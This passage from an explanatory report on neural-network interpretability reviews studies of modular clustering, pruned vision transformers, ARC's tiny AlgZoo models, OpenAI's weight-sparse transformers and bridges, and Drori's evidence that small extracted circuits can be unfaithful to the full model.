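Golechha and colleagues used ablation to test whether each cluster was sufficient or necessary for a class of images. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, one cluster was sufficient for ships and another for trucks, and a third was both necessary and sufficient for deer. The ship cluster also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers suggested that all three have a pointed front end.

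The earlier versions of the paper took these results as evidence that modular training produces specialised clusters. The third version reports that the clusters are no more specialised than those in a network trained without the penalty, though the circuits are still smaller. It doesn't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is its added comparisons with non-modular networks, which the earlier versions lacked. Four clusters share ten classes, so some cluster will do best on each class, and switching off 16 of a layer's 64 neurons will hurt some classes more than others in almost any network. The ship and deer results are real, but the comparison is needed to show whether the training caused them. Filan and colleagues solved the same problem for the n-cut with shuffled copies.

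The third version also revises its account of the GPT-2 small results. The researchers took text that the full model predicted correctly, switched on one of four clusters at a time, and compared a clustered model with one given the same further training without the penalty. They originally interpreted the results to mean that the clustered model usually needed only one or two clusters for a prediction, while the ordinary model often needed three or four. About 30% of the samples seemed to rely on all four clusters in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered one.

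But an appendix to the paper defines the count differently, as the number of clusters that fail when left on alone. A count of one therefore means that three of the four clusters can each make the prediction without the others. If the clusters were specialised, the count would usually be three, because only one cluster would succeed. On the appendix's definition, the clustered model has redundant clusters, which is nearly the opposite of specialisation. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their modular addition network, whose three branches all worked on the same answer.

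The result on circuit size has held up better. For each class of image, the researchers removed connections one by one as long as this did not hurt the network's answers for that class, and measured the remaining circuit as a share of the whole network. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network were on average about 61% larger than those in the clustered one.

The clustering penalty probably causes some of this directly. The clustered layer in the CIFAR-10 network has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, of which 1,024 lie inside one of the four clusters. The penalty pushes the other 3,072 towards zero, which makes them easy to remove in a search for unneeded connections. The layer holds only about 1.5% of the network's roughly 267,000 weights, so this matters a lot if the circuits have a few thousand weights and very little if they are much larger. A smaller circuit leaves less to examine, but a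 person still has to work out what it does.

Golechha and colleagues also argue from theory that modular layers should be simpler. The number of nearly perpendicular feature directions a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons. If we ignore a constant that depends on how much overlap is allowed, a layer of 64 neurons can hold about e^64 directions, or 6 × 10^27. If the layer is split into four modules of 16 neurons and every feature must lie inside one module, it can hold only about 4 × e^16, or 36 million. An SAE would then have far fewer directions to search.

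They make a similar argument about linear regions. A network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero behaves like a linear formula within each region of its input space, and they calculate that a modular layer has far fewer regions. This is true of each module on its own, but any state of one module can occur with any state of another, so the possible combinations multiply across the whole layer. The argument does support studying modules one at a time. However, it concerns an upper limit on what a layer could represent, and lowering that limit does not make the features the layer actually learns any easier to recognise.

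### A pruned vision transformer at five levels

The pruned weights of the vision transformer DeiT-III were clearly more modular than the dense model's, and Zhang also tested whether the pruned network was easier to explain. Zhang compared the dense and pruned versions on their weights, single neurons, SAE features, circuits for particular classes, and attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most for a decision. The comparison again included the dense copy that Zhang retrained without pruning.

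| Measure | Dense | Dense, retrained | 70% pruned, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well single units distinguish classes (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Spread of a unit's responses over classes (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Activity that an SAE can reconstruct | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Attribution score, adjusted for confidence (higher is better) | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 |

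Entropy measures how widely a unit's responses are spread across the 1,000 classes. It is 0 for a unit that responds to only one class and 6.91 for one that responds equally to all of them. Both the dense and the pruned models are close to the middle of this range, so a typical unit in either responds to many classes.

Retraining alone changed the neuron measures more than pruning did. It lowered the score for distinguishing classes by 0.080, and pruning after retraining raised the score by only 0.018. In a second model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score. SAE reconstruction dropped by about five points between the original model and the pruned one, but about three of those points came from retraining, so a retrained dense copy is needed to isolate the effect of pruning. After pruning, the SAE features were slightly less selective in DeiT-III, and results were mixed in DeiT-B. These feature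 comparisons are rather weak, because between 68% and 86% of the SAE features never became active and the SAEs fitted the pruned models less well.

Attribution scores are just as easy to misread. They measure how quickly a model becomes confident of the right class as an image is restored piece by piece, starting with the parts the map marks as most important. Retraining raised the dense model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, so its raw score would have risen even if the maps were no better. Dividing the score by confidence removed most of the apparent gain.

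Sparsity seemed to help most with circuits. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. A circuit in the 70% pruned model used 12.9% of the network's connections, compared with 32.4% in the dense model. But it used more of the network's nodes, 41.6% compared with 29.0%. Zhang suggested that pruning weakens individual neurons and so forces the model to spread its computation over more of them.

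In the November revision, Zhang changed the method to compare circuits that match their models equally closely, because a circuit that only roughly reproduces a model's decisions can be smaller than one that reproduces them well. The revision also shows that training the circuits on images sorted by class exaggerates the size difference between models. With these corrections, circuits in models pruned to 70% by Wanda, the study's main pruning method, contained only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more nodes than the dense model's circuits. With magnitude pruning, the difference was about 2 points.

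Pruned circuits have fewer connections mostly because the whole network has fewer. A circuit in the dense model contains about 23% of the model's weights, and a circuit in the pruned model contains about 24% of the weights that survive pruning. At 70% sparsity, 30% of the weights survive, so the pruned circuit contains about 7% of the original number, roughly a third as many as the dense circuit. A person tracing it by hand would have less to trace, but pruning has not concentrated the decision in a smaller share of the network.

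Zhang also tested whether pruning spreads computation over more neurons, by training simple classifiers that used only the most informative units in a layer. In the early blocks, classifiers using eight units identified a class about as well in the 70% pruned model as in the retrained dense one, scoring 0.880 and 0.884, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So spreading does not seem to explain the extra nodes. Pruned models are also more fragile, losing more accuracy when random nodes are fixed at their averages, which may explain part of the difference. But Zhang found that magnitude-pruned and Wanda-pruned models that are equally fragile still differ in circuit size.

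The study's best test of functional modularity compares how much related and unrelated classes share their circuits. If more modular weights meant more separate functions, two kinds of bird should share more of their circuits than a bird and a musical instrument, and pruning should widen the difference. In the dense model, the difference in overlap was small but measurable, at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 70% and 90% sparsity it was still 0.022 to 0.024, although the weights had become much more modular. The part of the network that nearly every class uses did not shrink either.

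The circuits do seem to identify something real. When Zhang restored the weights that pruning had removed from the dense circuit of one class, the model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on that class, far more than when Zhang restored the same number of weights elsewhere. This makes the lack of simplification more convincing, since the method is unlikely to have measured only noise.

Zhang started with a dense model and then removed weights. Gao and colleagues kept their language models sparse throughout training and did find much smaller circuits than in dense models, so it may matter when weights are set to zero. They also treat circuit size as "only a proxy for interpretability". For three tasks, they inspected the pruned circuits by hand, removed nodes that did nothing useful, and checked their description of each remaining node by changing its activation.

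### When a tiny network still resists explanation

Even very small networks may be hard to explain completely. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC's researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and did not fully understand it.

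ARC holds explanations to a demanding standard. An explanation should let someone estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on many examples and counting the mistakes. One test is whether the estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random testing does with the same amount of computation. Another is how many bits of surprising information the explanation relies on, where checking whether a weight is positive or negative counts as one bit. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to produce the model.

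ARC's researchers successfully explained the model with 10 parameters. It reads two numbers in sequence with two hidden neurons and has to identify the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. The researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions, found a simple linear formula for the model's output in each, and calculated almost exactly this error rate from the weights. Their explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 for two pairs of nearly equal coefficients.

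They also used what they had learned to write down a perfect model in which all ten weights are 1 or −1. After it reads 3, its neurons hold 3 and 0. After it reads 5, the first neuron holds −3 + 5 = 2, and the second holds 3 − 5, which the network replaces with zero. The output weights then give scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the model correctly points to the 3.

Checking every region this way becomes impossible as the number of steps grows, because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter model, which handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of random testing, but were less sure they had understood the model fully.

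The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for groups of neurons nearly isolated from the rest and found a pair, neurons 2 and 4. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the pair's previous values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is always the largest number so far. On the numbers 3, 5 and 2, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0).

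Three more neurons build on this pair to compute maxima that leave one number out. These help with the task because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to design a model by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. It has more neurons than the trained model, and they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their design. They also used approximations without accounting for the errors, which grow as the neurons become more complicated.

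Someone could know a lot about this model and still fail ARC's test. A less strict standard might count the five decoded neurons as a good partial explanation, but a partial explanation can't rule out that the rest of the network does something unexpected. The five neurons ARC's researchers decoded had few strong connections, and most of the other eleven were more densely connected.

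## How are transformers trained with mostly zero weights, and what do their circuits look like?

Zhang pruned a network that had already learned its task. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limit the number of nonzero weights during training, so the network has to learn with few connections. Some of the circuits in their language models are small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. But these circuits handle narrow tasks in Python code, and the models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability.

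### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer is the kind of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. It splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, or punctuation) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token it holds a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each place in the list is a channel, and most of the OpenAI models have 2,048 channels. Every layer reads from some channels and adds its results to others.

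Transformers have two kinds of layer. MLP layers contain neurons like those described earlier, and they work on one token at a time. Attention layers carry information between tokens through units called heads. A head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match better. It then outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention. If a token with value 2 gets 90% of the attention and a token with value −1 gets 10%, the output is 1.7.

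The OpenAI team counts each neuron, each residual channel, and each query, key or value channel in an attention head as a node of a circuit. These nodes are much smaller than those in earlier studies, which often treated a whole head as one unit. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao compares the new circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The older circuit has more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, and it leaves out the MLP layers. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's team needed about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the older circuit came from an existing model and the new ones come from models built to be easy to read.

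### Training under a tightening limit

The models usually have eight layers and are trained on Python code that OpenAI generated with two GPT-4 models. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to the full variety of Python. Training differs from the ordinary procedure mainly in steps 3 and 4.

1. Start with a dense network and measure its prediction error on a batch of code.
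2. Adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, including weights that are currently zero.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new batches, and lower the number of entries that may survive a little at a time over the first half of training.
5. Hold the limit fixed for the second half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero by then.

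Suppose a matrix has four entries, 0.90, −0.07, 0 and 0, and at most two can be nonzero. Step 2 changes them to 0.91, −0.05, 0.08 and −0.01. The two largest in magnitude are now 0.91 and 0.08, so the third connection replaces the second. The network can therefore keep changing which connections it uses throughout training, whereas the magnitude pruning described earlier removes a weight permanently.

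Gao and colleagues found that the gradual tightening helped only if they also raised the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in step 2) as the number of nonzero weights fell. They also made an exception to step 3 and kept a weight if removing it would leave a neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, because neurons with very few connections tend to stop responding to anything.

The model's activations are also limited, though less strictly than its weights. At each node location, the model keeps roughly the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. The researchers found that some activation sparsity improves the balance between capability and interpretability, but too much worsens it. They also found signs that sparse weights produce sparse activations on their own, since activations became more sharply concentrated as the weights became sparser.

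The only dense part of the model is a table that stores, for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, how likely every other token is to come next. The table is easy to understand even when it is full, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often appear in pairs.

### Cutting out the part that does one task

Even with 999 of every 1,000 weights set to zero, the model is too large to understand as a whole. The researchers therefore wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the part of the model that handles each one. In every task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to continue a variable with ".add" if it is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

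The extraction step is also called pruning, but it removes nodes and leaves the surviving weights as they are. Each node gets a number between −1 and 1, and it counts as switched on if the number is positive. A node that is off always outputs its average activation. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets how much each extra node costs. A tiny change in a node's number usually doesn't switch it on or off, so the adjustment procedure would get no signal about which way to move. The researchers solve this by using a smooth curve in place of the sudden switch when they calculate the adjustments. At the end, they search for the number of nodes at which the circuit reaches a loss of exactly 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

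Extracting the circuits takes a lot of tuning, and the researchers ran the extraction 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task. The learned switches produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss, a method that takes less compute.

The researchers average over all of the training text, which is a stricter standard than averaging over the prompts of one task. Every prompt in the quotation-mark task contains an open string, for instance, so if they used the task average, a node that marks open strings would still supply that information after the algorithm had supposedly removed the node.

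### Smaller circuits at the same level of ability

Circuit size is measured mainly by the number of edges. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same loss on ordinary code and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. When they ablated only the circuit, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this kind of ablation.

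The equal-loss comparison matters because a weak model could have small circuits simply because it has learned little. It doesn't rule out the possibility, consistent with Zhang's results, that the circuits have fewer edges only because the whole network does. Drori's *weak sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) provides evidence against this explanation. It repeated the work on models trained on simple children's stories and counted nodes. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage therefore depends on the task, but it isn't just a result of having fewer weights to count. Drori also found cases in which an extracted circuit works differently from the full model.

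Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding more units while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives a better trade-off between circuit size and prediction quality. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), this suggests that models could become both more capable and easier to interpret as they grow. However, a larger model needs more computation, because the hardware still has to process the added weights even though nearly all of them are zero. Training for longer improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger.

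### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and OpenAI describes it in four steps.

1. The opening mark enters the residual stream. Single and double marks appear in separate channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One neuron responds to both kinds of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
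3. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the current token.
4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

To illustrate step 3 with invented numbers, suppose the query times the key is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The head converts these products to shares of attention by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94%. The value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens. The head therefore outputs about 0.94 if the string began with a double mark and −0.94 if it began with a single one, however many of the nine other tokens come after the opening mark.

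The query in this circuit appears to be the same at every token, which simplifies the description because only the key determines where the head attends. When the researchers replaced the query with a constant on all of the training text, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore accounts for most but not quite all of the query's effect.

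One channel in the circuit also has a clear meaning outside the task. Across the full training text, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers say they chose this example because it was unusually clean. According to Gao's essay, neurons and connections picked at random from the rest of the model are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in these circuits.

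### Counting brackets

The second task asks whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. The model doesn't count brackets exactly. An attention layer averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to one residual channel, number 1249. The strength of this channel represents the depth of nesting, and a later attention layer turns it into a prediction of a single or double bracket. (This is a case where the size of an activation carries information, as well as whether it is on or off.)

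Averaging over the text can cause errors on long inputs that an exact count would avoid. In a simplified version, the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so both predictions are right. But if the nested list is 100 tokens long, its average drops to 0.02 and the model wrongly predicts a single bracket.

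Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake and confirmed it on the full model, with no nodes removed. The errors varied with the strength of channel 1249. They also caused the opposite error by placing a code comment designed to confuse the circuit before a flat list, which led the model to predict two brackets. In the simplified version, one extra opening bracket in the comment would raise the average for a 20-token flat list from 0.05 to 0.10.

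A circuit description that predicts new mistakes in the intact model must have captured something about how the model works. Such a prediction is better evidence than the circuit's size, because a pruning algorithm can get a low loss on the prompts it was tuned for in several ways. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they average in much the same way, although the same mistake could have a different cause.

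The explanation above covers only part of the circuit, six channels connected to the rest of the network by 283 edges. The complete circuit also includes 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, with another 1,217 edges. The researchers left these out because they seemed to repeat or amplify what earlier nodes had already computed. In one check, they replaced a middle attention layer's output to channel 1249 with a scaled copy of the earlier layer's output. The loss on training text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution. They warn that rescaling like this can also hide superposition, so each use needs to be checked.

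For the task about sets and strings, the explanation is only partial. When the code first defines a variable called "current", a head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again later, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type forward. This part of the circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges, and the researchers think it might be hard to understand without prompts made for the task. OpenAI has published the weights as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so other researchers can examine both this circuit and the bracket circuit.

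### Bridges to existing models

The circuits described so far belong to models that are useful only for research. To study an ordinary dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges. Each bridge sits between layers and consists of two learned maps, one from the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and one in the other direction. The sparse model learns to predict code as usual, with three added requirements.

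- Each map's translation should be close to the other model's real activations at that point.
- If the dense model processes the text up to some layer and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the prediction should match the dense model's own.
- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

In a four-layer model, each layer could come from either network, which gives 16 possible combinations. To approximate training on all of them, the researchers trained only on those that switch once from one network to the other.

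They then used the bridges to change the dense model's behaviour in two experiments. For the quotation-mark task, they found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of mark. They gave the models a string with a double mark, calculated how the channel would differ if the mark were single, translated that difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second experiment, they used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. The change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", where a new line belongs, but the effect was weaker.

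Both experiments show that a direction found in the sparse model also affects the dense one. They don't show that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps, and the researchers chose the two channels by hand. As indirect evidence, they also report that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens well or poorly. The correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. Any two competent models would probably do poorly on the same unpredictable tokens, so this is weak evidence about their circuits.

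### What the method costs

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, mostly because of how processors work. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits it reserves for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the rest. Nonzero weights scattered at random through a matrix don't form dense blocks, so they can't use the faster circuits. Special hardware would help only partly, because it would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place.

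Training is also inefficient. A zero weight can become nonzero again at any step, so the standard procedure calculates an adjustment for every weight and then discards nearly all of the adjustments. It also stores running averages for every weight, and the models learned noticeably worse when the researchers stored fewer. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method will never produce an interpretable frontier model from scratch, and that they could not use it to fully interpret an existing one either.

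They also report that keeping the circuits readable is hard beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this and the cost of training as open problems a year later. Even in the smaller models, some nodes in the circuits have more than one meaning, especially on harder tasks. The researchers suggest that wider models might fix this, because these models have only thousands of channels, while SAEs often have millions of features. It's also possible that a little superposition is useful to a network, in which case more width wouldn't remove it.

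*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested the released models and found less encouraging results. It compared circuits for the same task across different prompt templates. These circuits overlapped more in sparser models, which would be a good sign if the models had learned one general method for the task, but circuits for different tasks also overlapped more. The paper suggests that sparser models may rely more on nodes with several meanings, and that they still use a separate circuit for each template. If so, small circuits may be small partly because their nodes serve several functions.

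The paper acknowledges that circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large even under optimistic assumptions, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. When Gao announced the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how the approach could extend to something like a model's high-level goals, which would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In the announcement, Gao and colleagues say their main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which researchers could learn what to look for in stronger models. Gao's essay proposes a nearer target, an interpretable GPT-1. It also suggests using bridges to explain an existing model on a narrow slice of its data. The paper's examples of such slices are deception and refusal.

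### Cheaper and larger versions

Some later work uses the same method with less compute. Drori published code that trains sparse models about three times faster than OpenAI's and includes pruning and bridges. This makes the work easier to repeat but closes little of the 100-fold gap in compute between sparse and dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes another of Drori's designs, which joins a sparse core to a dense output layer and loses less capability than a fully sparse model does.

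Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logical proofs, with between 25% and 90% of the weights set to zero. For their detailed circuits they chose 75%, which leaves about 104 million nonzero weights. That is more than the number at which the OpenAI team ran into difficulty, but these models are far less sparse and the proofs are much simpler than Python code. Accuracy at 75% was good on a narrow set of proofs and fell when the training examples varied more in their format. When a proof combined several rules, the circuit contained components that were missing from the circuits for each rule alone. Ablating these components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs and mostly left accuracy on single-rule proofs unchanged. Sheng and Fu also found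 that the connections in a dense model's circuits overlapped little with those in a sparse model's, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. This is a reason to be cautious about treating sparse models as stand-ins for dense ones when no bridge connects them.

Starting from a trained dense model may take less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between them takes a few inputs through A and feeds a few outputs through B. A unit with 20 inputs and 30 outputs has 50 edges but contributes to 600 entries of the product, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one. They choose A and B to reproduce W's outputs on a small sample of text.

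They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way and compared the result with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights but was trained from scratch by the OpenAI method.

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 Small | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| The same, after further training of the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
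| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factorised model matched the loss of the model trained from scratch with less than 1% of the tokens. That count excludes GPT-2's original training text, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain an existing model. However, the further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking the circuits belong to a modified copy of GPT-2. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of broadly similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect or even helped, so the method had failed to find a necessary circuit.

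This comparison is weak evidence against sparse training as Gao and colleagues used it, because only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in their sparsest models. The small circuits appear as the weights become much sparser. Yan and colleagues showed that moderate sparsity takes little compute to reach. They also factorised single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights (Qwen3.5-27B) and found circuits with fewer edges than those from a trained replacement network. They advise against assuming that every unit has one meaning or works independently of the others.

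Other researchers leave the weights dense and make the attention connections sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains existing models of up to 7 billion weights so that attention uses only about 0.4% of its connections, with no loss of predictive ability. The circuits for particular tasks then have up to 100 times fewer edges. But these edges connect whole heads and MLP layers, so a reader still has to work out what happens inside each one.

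*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on children's stories and allows only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. Another language model described each of 100 neurons from examples of text that activated it, then used only the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Limiting the active neurons reduced the model's ability modestly, since a model about 2.3 times as wide could make up for cutting their number from 64 to eight.

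These circuits are small too. In a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the model's probability for "eat", and without them that probability fell to about a fifth of its normal level. Across 15 other examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction, whereas an OpenAI circuit has to work on every prompt in a task. Each neuron also reads from all 256 channels of the residual stream through weights that are still dense.

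## Do small circuits show what the model really does?

The small circuits in the last section came from a search that switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss low. A circuit can pass that test and still reach its answers differently from the full model. By the usual definition, given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if ablating every edge outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. This definition only compares answers, but an explanation should also let people predict what the model will do on inputs they haven't tried, which requires the circuit to do the same computation as the model.

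In February 2026, Jacob Drori tested circuits from sparse models against this stricter standard in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Drori repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and found that a small, easy-to-read circuit can still misdescribe the model.

### Drori's replication

Drori trained two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple children's stories. In the sparse ones, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. There were three tasks:

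- choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her"
- ending a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the two-name task, a head attends most strongly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is, and passes on that name's gender.

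Drori changed the method to set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

### Four tests of the circuits

Drori first tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task. The prompts were those of the he-or-she task, but the required next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The algorithm still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to giving the required word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still few, and anyone who saw only that circuit would conclude that the model follows a rule it has never learned.

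Next, Drori compared attention in the circuit and the full model. The he-or-she circuit uses one attention head, which in the full model finds the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The circuit leaves this step out because it contains no query or key nodes, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still gets the answer because its only remaining value nodes fire strongly on names and hardly at all on other words. For example, if a value node outputs −1 for a male name and 0 for everything else, averaging evenly over seven tokens gives −0.14, which is weak but has the right sign.

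Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the score for "him" when positive. In the full model, its activation at the last token doesn't depend on the first name at all. Another node detects questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. A third changed less, since it separates the genders in both models, but it is positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names after.

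A node's activation is a sum over its inputs, so deleting some inputs can easily change what the node responds to. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found an example in GPT-2, which uses a circuit of 26 attention heads to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Faumi removed 30% of the model's neurons by magnitude pruning but kept all 26 heads. The heads that normally promote the right name then suppressed it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time.

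Drori's last test used prompts that the search had not seen. For the two-name task, the search used only prompts whose names had opposite genders. Two rules work equally well on these prompts: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender. They differ on "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", where the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model is right 89% of the time when the genders differ and 81% of the time when they are the same, so it can't be relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with the same settings and data but different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits had learned only the second rule and were almost always wrong when the genders were the same, so the rule a researcher would have reported depended on chance.

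### Deleting parts is a way of programming

Searching for nodes to delete is a form of training. The weights stay fixed, but the algorithm chooses whether to keep or delete each node and adjusts these choices until the loss is low. A model with 5,000 nodes has more than 10^78 possible subsets of 30 nodes.

Suppose two nodes affect the choice between "is" and "when". On a male name, node A raises the score of "is" over "when" by 3 and node B lowers it by 3. On a female name, they do the reverse. In the full model their effects cancel, so it prefers neither word. If the search deletes B, the circuit favours "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, giving the favoured word a probability of about 95% if these are the only two options. If it deletes A instead, the same weights produce a circuit that follows the opposite rule, even though the full model follows neither rule.

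Drori points to earlier work in which similar masks achieved good results on vision tasks even in networks with random weights. One commenter on the post compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, arguing that if you search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, you will find one that works as a screw, but a screw's shape can still tell you something about its purpose. Drori replied that the lottery ticket researchers train their small networks after selecting them, whereas the networks in the cited work keep their random weights, and the commenter accepted the correction. The commenter's point still has some force, because circuits in a trained network may well be real. But good performance on the task can't show this, since a random network can produce it too.

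Zhang found a similar problem in vision transformers. Zhang used the search to find a circuit that labels images of one class as an unrelated class. The resulting circuit used 19% of the dense model's nodes and reached 92.9% accuracy on images that the search had not seen. When Zhang gave the images random labels, accuracy on new images was 52.5%, close to chance. So the search can connect features the network already has to a new answer, but it can't create a pattern where none exists. Drori's nonsense task is consistent with this, since it depends on gender, which the model represents.

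A circuit can also do its task better than the model it came from. In a heavily pruned model, circuits that Zhang trained on the correct labels separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model. To avoid this, Zhang trained each circuit to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes. This training doesn't reward a circuit for outperforming the model, but the circuit could still reach the same decisions through a different computation.

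### How layer normalisation helps small circuits

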